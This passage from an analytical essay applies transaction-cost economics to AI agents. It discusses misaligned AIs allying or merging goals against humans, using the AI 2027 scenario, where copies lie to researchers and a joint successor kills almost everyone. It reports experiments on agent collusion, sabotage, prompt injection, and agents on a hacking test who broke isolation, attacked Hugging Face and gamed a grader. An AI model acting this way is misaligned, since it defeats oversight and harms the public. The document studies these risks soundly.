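The telegraph also favoured firms indirectly. It enlarged markets, which encouraged mass production, and some mass producers found that independent distributors could not handle their output. Larger markets also gave buyers more suppliers to consult. If each message costs a tenth as much but a buyer contacts twenty times as many suppliers, its spending on messages doubles. Yates counts this as a disadvantage of markets, although a buyer would contact that many only if it expected to gain. Overall, she found a relative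 shift towards firms, even though markets were handling more transactions than ever.

Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted the opposite for computers in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986; full argument published in 1987). They reasoned that markets usually have lower production costs than firms, because many buyers share the same suppliers, but higher coordination costs. If computers make all coordination cheaper, this disadvantage matters less. They expected firms to keep their advantage in products that are hard to describe and tailored to one customer.

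Their main example was airline tickets. After airlines introduced computerised booking, travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35 to 70 percent, taking business from the airlines' own sales departments. United Airlines' system at first let agents book only United flights. American Airlines then offered a system with every airline's flights, but listed its own first. Rival airlines and the regulator eventually forced both companies to remove the bias. Malone and colleagues suggested that artificial intelligence might one day supply "automated buyers' agents" to choose flights for travellers.

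Their argument resembles the software example above, where communication is most of the cost of trading. But they also count the danger of dealing with opportunistic partners among the coordination costs of markets, and faster communication doesn't make a partner more honest. An airline ticket is a favourable example for their argument because it is easy to describe and the airline is easy to find if something goes wrong.

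### Did computers make firms smaller?

*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1991; journal version 1994) seemed to support the prediction. It compared American industries' stocks of information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Industries that invested more in the technology later had smaller firms, and the link was strongest after two to three years.

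Much later, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found the reverse in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*. In US Census data on individual firms, those that came to use information technology more intensively grew larger, and their sales grew more than their employment. Statistical tests suggest that the technology probably caused the growth.

These results are hard to apply to mergers because a firm's size is a poor measure of how much of its own work it does. A hotel chain can grow by opening more hotels without taking over a laundry. If it also replaces its laundry staff with a contractor, its sales may rise while its employment falls. A better test would record who did the same task before and after a new technology arrived.

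### Two kinds of computer in a truck

Baker and Hubbard ran a test of this kind on American freight in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003). A company can ship goods in its own trucks or hire a carrier. In the late 1980s, truck owners began installing two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders logged the driver's speed and the length of each stop, and the office read the log after the trip. More advanced devices also reported the truck's location and let the office exchange messages with the driver on the road.

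Trip recorders mainly help companies supervise drivers. Drivers who also unload and sort the goods can spend too long on that work and make up the time by speeding. Companies that want this extra service tend to use their own trucks, and the recorder's log of each stop makes the drivers easier to manage.

Exchanging messages with drivers on the road mainly helps with finding their next load. Few companies have enough goods to fill a truck in both directions, so somebody has to find a customer for the return journey. Outside carriers are better at this because they know many customers and keep more of the profit from a good match. Knowing where trucks currently are makes this advantage more valuable.

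Baker and Hubbard used government surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 that covered about 72,000 tractor-trailers. They sorted the trucks into groups by home state, cargo, trailer and distance, such as trucks from New Jersey that hauled chemicals long distances in tank trailers, and followed 2,773 of these groups over time. Almost no trucks had either device in 1987, but 34 percent had one by 1997.

The two devices had opposite effects. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by an extra 20 percentage points, the share of trucks that companies owned themselves rose by about 2 points more than elsewhere. Where 20 percent of trucks switched from trip recorders to the advanced device, the outside carriers' share rose by about 3 points. Trip recorders seemed to affect ownership only for cargo such as packaged food, which drivers often help unload. Baker and Hubbard found no effect for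 lumber, machinery and other goods that drivers rarely handle, as their explanation predicts.

Truck owners chose which device to install, so something else might have caused both that choice and the change in ownership. For instance, a company whose shipments became more regular might have bought both trucks and trip recorders. To check for this, Baker and Hubbard used influences on adoption that should not affect ownership directly. One was how far trucks travelled outside their home state, since the devices simplified fuel-tax records for those trips. These estimates still linked the advanced device to outside carriers, but they were too imprecise to separate the effect of supervision from that of messages.

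According to the article, information technology made trucking firms larger in some cases and smaller in others. A companion paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2000), adds that the monitoring devices reduced driver ownership of trucks, especially on long hauls. Owning a truck gives a driver a reason to treat it well, and a company that can monitor its drivers needs that incentive less.

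Nicholas Bloom and colleagues drew a similar distinction within firms in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), a study of American and European manufacturers. Plant managers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where internal networks made communication easier, presumably because they could more easily refer questions to headquarters. The study concerns authority within a firm, so it doesn't show whether easier communication leads firms to merge.

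AI agents may get better supervision and better communication at the same time. If A can read a complete log of what B does, it has the equivalent of a trip recorder, which makes common control easier. Being able to query thousands of suppliers at once would give A something like the advanced device, which makes trade easier. In trucking, the advanced device improved both supervision and communication, but communication had the larger effect, and on balance freight moved to outside carriers. Baker and Hubbard concluded that on-board computers helped push companies towards outsourcing in the 1990s, but they left open whether other industries would show the same pattern.

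### Forecasts of cheaper markets

Several economists expect AI agents to lower the cost of using markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could compare prices, negotiate, and write and monitor contracts very cheaply, and that this would significantly change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

They also describe how markets could get worse. If an AI writes job applications at almost no cost, applicants will send far more of them, and employers will struggle to find the right person. Suppose A invites bids for a supply contract. When a bid costs 5 to prepare, only eight serious suppliers bid, and A spends 2 checking each one. Preparing and checking the bids costs 56 in total. When bids are free, 200 suppliers bid, and A spends 400 checking them. Even if each check cost a quarter as much, the total would still be 100.

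A could solve the problem by charging 5 for each bid. The same eight suppliers would then bid, paying A the 40 they previously spent on paperwork, and A would spend 16 on checking. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to adopt such charges. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, has introduced a system that lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. So the price of sending a message may fall to almost nothing and then rise again as recipients start charging.

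Easier communication could also prolong bargaining. People often settle because they have other things to do, but an agent can keep many negotiations open for months. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and buyers' agents may withhold information to get a better deal. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted.

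They suggest that agents might help with some private information. A job applicant may avoid asking about parental leave because the employer might infer that they plan to take it. If both sides committed their agents in advance to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers, the question would reveal nothing about the applicant. This works for facts that an agent has no reason to misstate or that the other side can check. It doesn't remove A's reason to understate what chips are worth to it.

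In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild argues that communication may stay expensive because some companies profit from the expense. Agents that use ordinary language could in principle deal with any service at almost no cost. But a large platform could let agents communicate only within its own system, which would make it hard for customers to leave. Communication costs would then depend on business decisions as much as on technology.

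### Forecasts of smaller firms

Klein and Wieczorek expect shared standards to break companies up into small suppliers. They accept that AI also makes it cheaper to monitor staff and pass on information inside a firm, which by itself would favour larger firms. They still expect firms to shrink because knowledge goes out of date. If keeping a tax program current costs 100 a year, a specialist can spread that over fifty customers at 2 each, while a firm with its own program pays the full 100. But a merged AI might not need the specialist, because it could spread the cost over its own copies.

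Their forecast also depends on how the cost of checking work grows as more agents contribute to it. For a task that involves k agents, they write this cost as

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

The first term is the cost of checking each agent's work separately. It grows slowly if the same tests work for many tasks, which makes γ less than 1. The second term is the cost of checking that the agents' work fits together, where q is the share of agents whose work has to fit. This term grows with the square of k because each pair needs checking.

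Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5. If nothing has to fit together, so q is 0, checking the work of four agents costs 2 and checking the work of sixteen costs 4. If q is 0.1, those costs rise to 3.6 and 29.6. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect independent suppliers to do well at research or drafting, where people can review each piece separately, and badly at running a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others. Building a chip around one agent's software is closer to running the ledger. So far Klein and Wieczorek have only anecdotal evidence that coordination costs behave as they predict.

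In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply their argument about accountability to companies that sell specialised AI for fields such as law and accounting. A general-purpose agent can now connect separate services, so customers have less reason to buy a complete package, and some companies should sell their expertise as a service that these agents can use. Others should keep selling the complete package, because their customers are paying for someone to take responsibility.

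Hydari and Muzaffar also warn that the company that runs the general-purpose agent gains power over its suppliers even if the connection uses an open standard. The company can build its own version of a supplier's service, or have its agent call on a competing supplier first. A supplier may connect easily and still depend on one customer.

| Forecast | Costs that fall | Costs that remain | Result |
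|---|---|---|---|
| Shahidi and colleagues | Search, bargaining, writing and monitoring contracts | Congestion, obscure prices, hidden information | Large changes in what firms make and buy |
| Rothschild | Communication, if platforms allow it | Barriers that platforms create | Open markets or lasting dominance by platforms |
| Klein and Wieczorek | Connecting suppliers | Checking that their work fits together | Smaller firms in fast-changing fields |
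| Hydari and Muzaffar | Assembling services from several suppliers | Taking responsibility for the result | Some packages break up and others survive |

Forecasts of larger firms, such as Dai's, instead start from a fall in the cost of organising. The two groups therefore disagree more about which other costs AI will reduce than about how it will change communication.

### Agents that work for someone

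All four forecasts in the table concern agents that serve human principals. Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside. For the agents they describe, learning what a user wants can take a lot of work. A person selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to rank them. A misaligned agent that trades for itself has no user to question, so it avoids that work.

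But a misaligned AI agent that has to hide its deals also can't use the courts to enforce them, and any messages it has to disguise take more work to send.

Suppose communication costs nothing and common control costs 30 a year, mostly for supervision. If courts enforce their contracts, trading costs two agents 15, so they stay separate. Without courts, trading costs them 40, so one agent works under the other, or they merge their goals if that costs less than 30. Cheap communication could therefore break up human firms while misaligned agents in the same economy, which can't rely on courts, have good reason to combine.

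## What the theory predicts in four cases

Several conditions together determine whether two AI agents trade, put one under the other's control or merge their goals. The table shows how each condition changes the cost of the three arrangements. Studies of human firms most strongly support the first row. The other rows are inferences from the theory, because nobody has measured these costs for AI agents.

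| If this rises | Trade | Common control | Merger of goals | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | Costs much more | Costs slightly more | Costs about the same | Either form of integration |
| Enforceability of promises | Costs less | Costs somewhat less | Costs about the same | Usually trade |
| Cost of checking a successor | No change | No change | Costs more | Trade or common control |
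| Closeness of goals | Costs less | Costs less | Costs less | Depends on which cost falls most |
| Expected length of the relationship | Costs recur for longer, though promises are easier to keep | Agency costs recur for longer | A one-time cost covers more years | Usually a merger of goals |

Closer goals make cheating less attractive. Suppose B can divert some of A's chips to its own project, so that B would gain 10 and A would lose 30. If B cares nothing for A's goals, it will take the chips. If it gives A's losses more than a third of the weight it gives its own gains, it won't take them, whether it trades with A or works under it. Agents with close goals also lose less if they merge on poor terms. Closer goals therefore reduce both the need to merge and the risk of merging.

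### Many copies of one model

Suppose A runs ten thousand copies of itself. Some copies design chips, others manage the power supply, and each remembers only its own work. As long as they all want the same outcome, they need no contracts.

The copies still have to share what they know. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the cost of doing so contextual transaction cost and argues that it is often the immediate cost of organising AI agents. The paper calculates it as a weighted sum of six items: computing and delay, handoffs between agents, detail lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, checking, and oversight. Suppose that dividing a design job among copies saves 30 and each handoff costs 4. Dividing the job is worthwhile with five handoffs but not with eight. Such costs affect how many copies should share a job, but they give the copies no reason to bargain with each other.

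In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which 300,000 copies of a misaligned AI, Agent-4, do research at an American company. No single copy minds being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence. In one of the two endings, the company cuts off the copies' shared memory. Their shared goals are then not enough to let them act together, and they tell contradictory lies when researchers question them in isolation.

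The theory predicts that copies of one model will behave like departments of a single organisation. Evidence that a copy's task changes its goals would reverse this prediction. For example, if the copies that design chips came to want chips for their own sake, they might hide supplies from the other copies, and A would have to supervise them.

### Two strong agents with different goals

Suppose that A and B come from rival developers and are about equally strong. If they are plotting against people, they have few other possible partners and no court to enforce their deals, which favours merging. But neither knows the other's design well, so a joint successor would take a lot of work to check. Either might also be shut down before the gains from merging exceeded the resources spent on it.

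LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an argument for merging by the blogger Scott Alexander. A paperclip-making AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against a thumbtack-making AI. Instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves as a new AI that fills the universe with a 60–40 mix of the two items. (A simple weighted sum of their goals would not guarantee such a mix.)

Alexander argues that merging is better than dividing the universe, because some resources suit one product more than the other. Suppose each of two planets has 100 tons of ore. A ton from the first makes three boxes of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and a ton from the second makes one box of paperclips or three of thumbtacks. If each AI gets half of each planet, they make 200 boxes each. A merged AI could make 300 boxes of each product. But the two AIs could make just as much by trading ore so that each has all of the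 planet that suits its product, so merging saves only the cost of arranging and enforcing that trade. Alexander adds that a merged AI would act as one toward any third party, whereas an ally might change sides.

### The joint successor in *AI 2027*

The other ending of *AI 2027* includes a merger of this kind. By 2028 Agent-4 has built a successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 and a Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, have different misaligned goals but agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 the United States and China decide to replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the two AIs have designed it to pursue a compromise between their own goals, and it later kills almost everyone. The AI Futures Project's later scenario also has an AI called Consensus-1, but that one only enforces a deal between AIs that keep separate goals.

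This is fiction, so it cannot show that real AIs would merge, but it helps identify the costs that would have to be low for them to do so. One is the cost of building a successor with the intended goals. According to *AI 2027*, building one is impossible today but will be easy once someone has solved the problem of aligning superintelligent AIs. Agent-4 has to solve that problem anyway to build Agent-5, so a merger adds only the cost of combining two sets of goals and satisfying the other side.

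Agent-4 also avoids defining its own complicated goals by designing Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 and leaving the details for later. Two AIs designing a successor together would find this harder, because they might disagree about the details.

Each side must also have nothing to gain by cheating during the handover. *AI 2027* points out that a side that broke the deal after replacing 30 percent of its infrastructure would have to fight that 30 percent as well as everything the other side has. If each side started with 100 units of infrastructure, the cheater would have 70 against 130. A much smaller partner gets less protection from this. Earlier in the story, the American company has twice as much computing power as China. If it started the handover with 200 units against 100, it would still have more than its opponents until it had replaced a quarter of its infrastructure.

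War must also be worse for the AIs than compromise. Agent-5 is well ahead of DeepCent-2 in 2028, so it might prefer to fight if it could win without heavy losses. In the story, both countries have built huge arsenals by 2029, which makes such a victory less likely.

The remaining transaction cost is enforcement, and people bear much of it. Because the merger looks like a peace agreement between governments, international monitors watch the United States replace its chips. Agents that could not disguise their merger this way would have to arrange their own inspections.

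The handover is more disruptive in the AI Futures Project's later scenario. Making enough of the special chips that run Consensus-1 takes nearly a year, and governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. The scenario's author tried endings without this kind of joint AI but ran into problems. The author also acknowledges taking the idea from *AI 2027*, so the two stories are not independent support for it.

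### Mergers that nobody can undo

Human firms can usually separate again after a merger. Kaplan and Weisbach (1992), in *The Success of Acquisitions*, studied large takeovers from 1971 to 1982 and found that the buyers had disposed of almost 44 percent of the acquired companies by the end of 1989. Cronqvist and Pély (2026), in *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early* (MIT Sloan Management Review), examined thousands of deals by large American companies and report that companies eventually undid 46 percent of them, after ten years on average.

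Agents that merge their goals may have no such way out. Once A and B have handed their assets to a successor, giving them back would usually make it harder for the successor to achieve its own goals. A and B could build in a rule for splitting up, but they would have to specify in advance when it applied.

Alvarez and Stenbacka (2006), in *Takeover Timing, Implementation Uncertainty, and Embedded Divestment Options*, modelled firms that can sell what they have bought. In their model, a firm will accept a less promising takeover if it expects to gain more from a later sale. It follows that agents should demand more from a merger they cannot undo.

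Another model shows how much waiting can be worth. Lukas, Pereira and Rodrigues (2018), in *M&A Dynamic Games, Threat Values and the Market for Corporate Control*, consider two firms whose gain from merging fluctuates and who cannot recover the cost of the merger. The firms should wait until the gain reaches

β/(β − 1) times the cost,

where β is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty increases. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no expected growth and volatility of 20 percent a year, β is 2, so they should wait until the gain is twice the cost. If volatility is 40 percent, they should wait until it is about 3.7 times the cost.

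The same reasoning applies if A and B are unsure whether they can build a sound successor. Suppose merging gains them 100 if their method works and loses them 60 if it fails, with even odds. Merging now is worth 20 on average. If they trade for another year, they lose 10 but learn from tests whether the method works, and they can merge only if it does. Waiting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 on average. If they could limit their loss to 15 by undoing a failed merger, merging now would be worth 42.5, and they would not wait.

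The risk of shutdown could make them hurry. If merging would protect them, in this example they should merge now when the chance of being shut down during the year is above 40 percent. They might also hurry if the coming year will reveal which of them will be stronger. Both might accept equal weights as insurance before they know, but the stronger one would refuse them afterwards.

The theory therefore predicts that two strong rivals will first form an alliance and trade cautiously, and will merge their goals only later, if at all. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner stay loyal to each other because neither can seize power alone. An easy and reliable test of a new AI's goals would reverse the prediction, because A and B could then merge without waiting.

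### A strong agent and a weak one

The theory of the firm mostly leaves out conquest because firms rarely have that option. Even in a hostile takeover, the buyer has to pay the shareholders. A strong enough misaligned agent could take another agent's assets without paying.

States sometimes have this option, and political scientists have applied transaction-cost reasoning to them. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, places relations between states on a scale from alliances to empires, according to who holds the residual control rights. The more closely a state controls its partner, the less it has to fear from the partner's opportunism, but the more resources it needs to govern the partner. Lake illustrates this by comparing American relations with Western Europe after the Second World War with Soviet relations with Eastern Europe.

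What the weaker side owns also matters. Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, argues that colonial powers were more likely to rule directly where their investors had put money into raw materials or farming than where they had invested in branches of manufacturing companies, because profits from raw materials and farming were easy to seize or protect. A mine can keep producing under a new owner, but a branch factory may need its parent company's expertise.

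This suggests that low asset specificity can have opposite effects. It favours trade between equals, because each can easily find another partner. But standard chips also work for whoever captures them, so a stronger agent may be tempted to seize them from a weaker one.

Suppose A's and B's assets are together worth 100 to whoever controls them. A would win a fight with probability 95 percent, but the fight would destroy 10. Attacking therefore gives A an expected 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and leaves B an expected 4.5. If merging their goals costs 6, they have 94 to share, and both can do better than by fighting. A will not accept less than 85.5, so B can get at most 8.5. If merging costs 15, only 85 is left, and A will prefer to attack. A peaceful arrangement therefore has to cost less than the damage from a fight. A threat can also affect the terms of a merger without being carried out. In the model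 by Lukas and colleagues, the possibility of a hostile takeover changes the firms' shares in a friendly merger but not its timing.

A might not need to attack B if A can replace it. If A can train a copy of itself to do B's work for 8 a year, B can't charge more than that. B also makes itself easier to replace by teaching A what it knows. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 shares its insights with the Chinese AI. Within weeks, the Chinese company freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because its own AI has become almost as capable.

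Once the theory allows for seizure, it predicts that a strong agent will take over or replace a weak one if that costs less than trading with it. If capture would destroy what the strong agent wants, the theory predicts a trade instead. For example, if the weak agent could erase the only copy of a skill that the strong agent needed, the strong agent would have to offer it a deal.

### Many small agents with assets they can redeploy

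Suppose a thousand agents each have a little money and some rented computing power that any of the others could use. An agent can switch trading partners if one cheats, so trading costs each agent only 0.1 a year. If they merged their goals, each would want to check that the successor gave its goals the agreed weight. If checking cost each agent 2, the merger would take twenty years to pay for itself. They could share one inspector, but only if they all trusted it.

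Dai expected even a large society of AIs to merge into one. In this example, the agents would do so only if checking became much easier or they expected a very long future. The agents also need protection from theft, because their assets would be useful to any thief. If they work openly through registered companies, human law can provide some of that protection.

The theory predicts that these agents will stay separate and trade. Klein and Wieczorek expect companies' records to remain costly to move. If the agents' records became as costly to move, the prediction would change, because the owner of the platform holding the records could dictate how the agents worked. The agents would then be under common control but still have separate goals.

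## What AI agents have done so far

Most experiments with teams of AI agents use copies of one model working on the same task. These teams are more like the copies of A than like A and B. Their members have no reason to cheat each other, so the experiments mainly measure the costs of organising that remain when agents share the same goals.

### Teams with a shared task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and only pooled their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement, and gave each team the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent.

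Teams of agents improved most over single agents on financial analysis, where several agents can read different documents at once. Single agents scored 35 percent on average, and teams with a coordinator scored 63 percent. The largest drop was on making items in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Single agents scored 57 percent there, while the four kinds of team scored between 17 and 35 percent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting it. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, then used much of its budget on messages.

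Coordination added substantial overhead even though the agents shared a goal. Compared with a single agent, the overhead was 58 percent for agents that only pooled their answers, 285 percent for teams with a coordinator and 515 percent for the mixed arrangement. As Rohin Shah argued, agents with the same goal still have to share information. Adding agents also tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

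*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens because of coordination.

The best size depends on the task, though. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A platform that recorded how the statements depended on each other solved this problem.

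A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without that platform or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. The team wrote a third as many tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. Better organisation may not explain all of this, because the second team used a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof. Formal proofs are also unusually easy to divide. A computer can check each helper's work, and Martin and colleagues supplied a list of 60 statements that fixed in advance how the main parts would fit together. Both kinds of checking in Klein and Wieczorek's formula would therefore have taken little effort.

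Agents have done less well on work whose parts depend on each other in unplanned ways. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Agents based on older models made conflicting changes, most of which never made it into the game. With most of the newer models, agents avoided conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

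Even agents that only have to talk to each other can fail to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire, and gave each agent only some of the relevant facts. The facts known to all four favored the wrong choice, while those known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups based on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This is a version of Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge, but without any conflict of interest. A merged AI might therefore still lose information between its parts, though the Mythos 5 result suggests better models lose much less.

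Copies also make the same choices, as Hadfield and Koh feared. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a limited computer system all flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117.

### Buying and selling

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market to study trade between agents. Each customer had an agent that looked for a restaurant or contractor meeting certain requirements, such as a particular dish and free parking. Each business had an agent that answered questions and made offers. When the market showed customers' agents the three best matches, the best models got customers close to the maximum possible value. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching dishes without checking requirements such as parking.

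Customers did worse when their agents saw longer lists of search results. In a market with 300 restaurants, showing agents a hundred results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4 percent with GPT-4o. Most models contacted few businesses however many they saw, and tended to accept the first offer they received. The first business to make an offer got the order between 60 and 100 percent of the time, while the third almost never did. Forecasts that AI agents will lower transaction costs assume that they will compare many suppliers, but these agents did not, even though sending a message took almost no effort.

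Some businesses also tried to deceive the customers' agents with false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent all their payments to the business that planted the instructions. Nobody in this market could build a reputation, because agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to their agents' mistakes rather than conflicting goals, so better models may avoid many of these mistakes.

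In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent one week buying and selling real goods on behalf of Anthropic employees. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents for 69 people made 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more per item when selling than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. People whose agents used the weaker model did not clearly notice the disadvantage. If the same gap appeared when agents bargained over the weights in a merger, the weaker agent might accept poor terms without realising it.

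The theory predicts trade in both these markets, because meals and second-hand goods require almost no investment specific to one trading partner. These markets can show how well agents trade, but not when agents would give up trading.

### Hold-up and broken promises

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested hold-up directly. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The product is worthless to anyone else. Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt the product, and the seller can only accept or refuse, so the buyer can hold the seller up by offering almost nothing.

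One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 or not at all. The buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller can expect to gain $7,000 by adapting it. If the buyer may instead let the option lapse and make a lower offer, the seller loses this protection. The table shows the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the product, both for agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and for people in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

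| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option with no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option with renegotiation | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents behaved exactly as the theory predicts for selfish, far-sighted players. Hoppe and Schmitz thought people treat even a renegotiable contract as a guide to what each side deserves, but the agents apparently did not. The results hardly changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit or the statement that the deal was a one-off.

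When the seller named the price instead, every seller without a contract adapted the product. A seller could earn $22,000 − $8,000 = $14,000 from the adapted product, compared with $10,000 from the unadapted one. But no seller adapted it under the renegotiable option, because the buyer could insist on paying $15,000, which would leave the seller only $7,000. Bargaining power therefore affected investment as the theory predicts, and a badly chosen contract could be worse than none. The agents met only once, so they had no future dealings to protect.

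Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have done worse. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents write incomplete contracts and then carry them out. The agents left out useful contingencies and got less value from their contracts than a simple rule of gradual concessions would have. They also broke contracts when it suited them. Forbidding breaches, or making the agents deal with each other repeatedly, reduced the cheating but often lowered the value of the contracts considerably.

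Models also have trouble filling gaps in contracts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid clauses from written contracts and asked models what those clauses said. The models were right 61 percent of the time, only 7.3 percentage points more often than when they could not see the rest of the contract. They seem to have relied heavily on the terms such contracts usually contain. Two misaligned agents making a secret deal would have no standard terms to rely on.

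*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. Agents with this preference would find it hard to do without courts. But some agents have cooperated without any enforcement. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched each other's public prices to the penny. An alliance did not need a contract because each seller could respond to a price cut with its own.

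### Copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of one model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, so identical weights did not prevent conflict between agents with different goals. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

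In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the best-performing version would win. One agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. After it won, the others handed over the program and gave up their assignments. This resembles the lottery version of Dai's merger, in which only the winner's goal survives. The losers did not back out, though opportunistic agents would have if they could. They may not have cared much about goals that came only from an instruction, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents whose goals come from training.

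### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

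Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They looked for a way to trick the automated grader into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Each agent had its own score, but a method that one agent found would help all the others. The agents were also generally willing to help those they called their peers.

The agent that started the main message board was running short of computing budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Under the rules the agents made for shared equipment, each item could have an owner, and others could ask for a pause or veto a change. In one case, an agent waited for an absent owner, announced a countdown and took over when nobody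 objected. In another, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which gave them a crude form of the legal identity that Hadfield and Koh say agents lack.

The group seems to have been more loosely organized than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). During its active periods, the main coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

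Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. This is at most weak evidence that they had merged their goals, because many of these volunteers had little budget left or believed that the grader would fail them anyway. Suppose an agent gives up a 2 percent chance of passing to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. That is worthwhile if it gives each of the others just 0.7 percent of the weight it gives itself. If its own chance were 50 percent, it would have to give each of them about 17 percent. Volunteers with good chances of passing would be much better evidence of a shared goal.

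In the theory's terms, the group was mostly an alliance, because the agents kept their own tasks and the coordinators could press them to cooperate but could not securely control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions one agent that considered the attack malicious and refused to take part. But the group also had some features of common control, since many agents accepted direction from others, which Coase regarded as the defining feature of a firm. If OpenAI had ranked the agents against each other, so that one agent's success lowered another's score, they would have had less reason to help each other.

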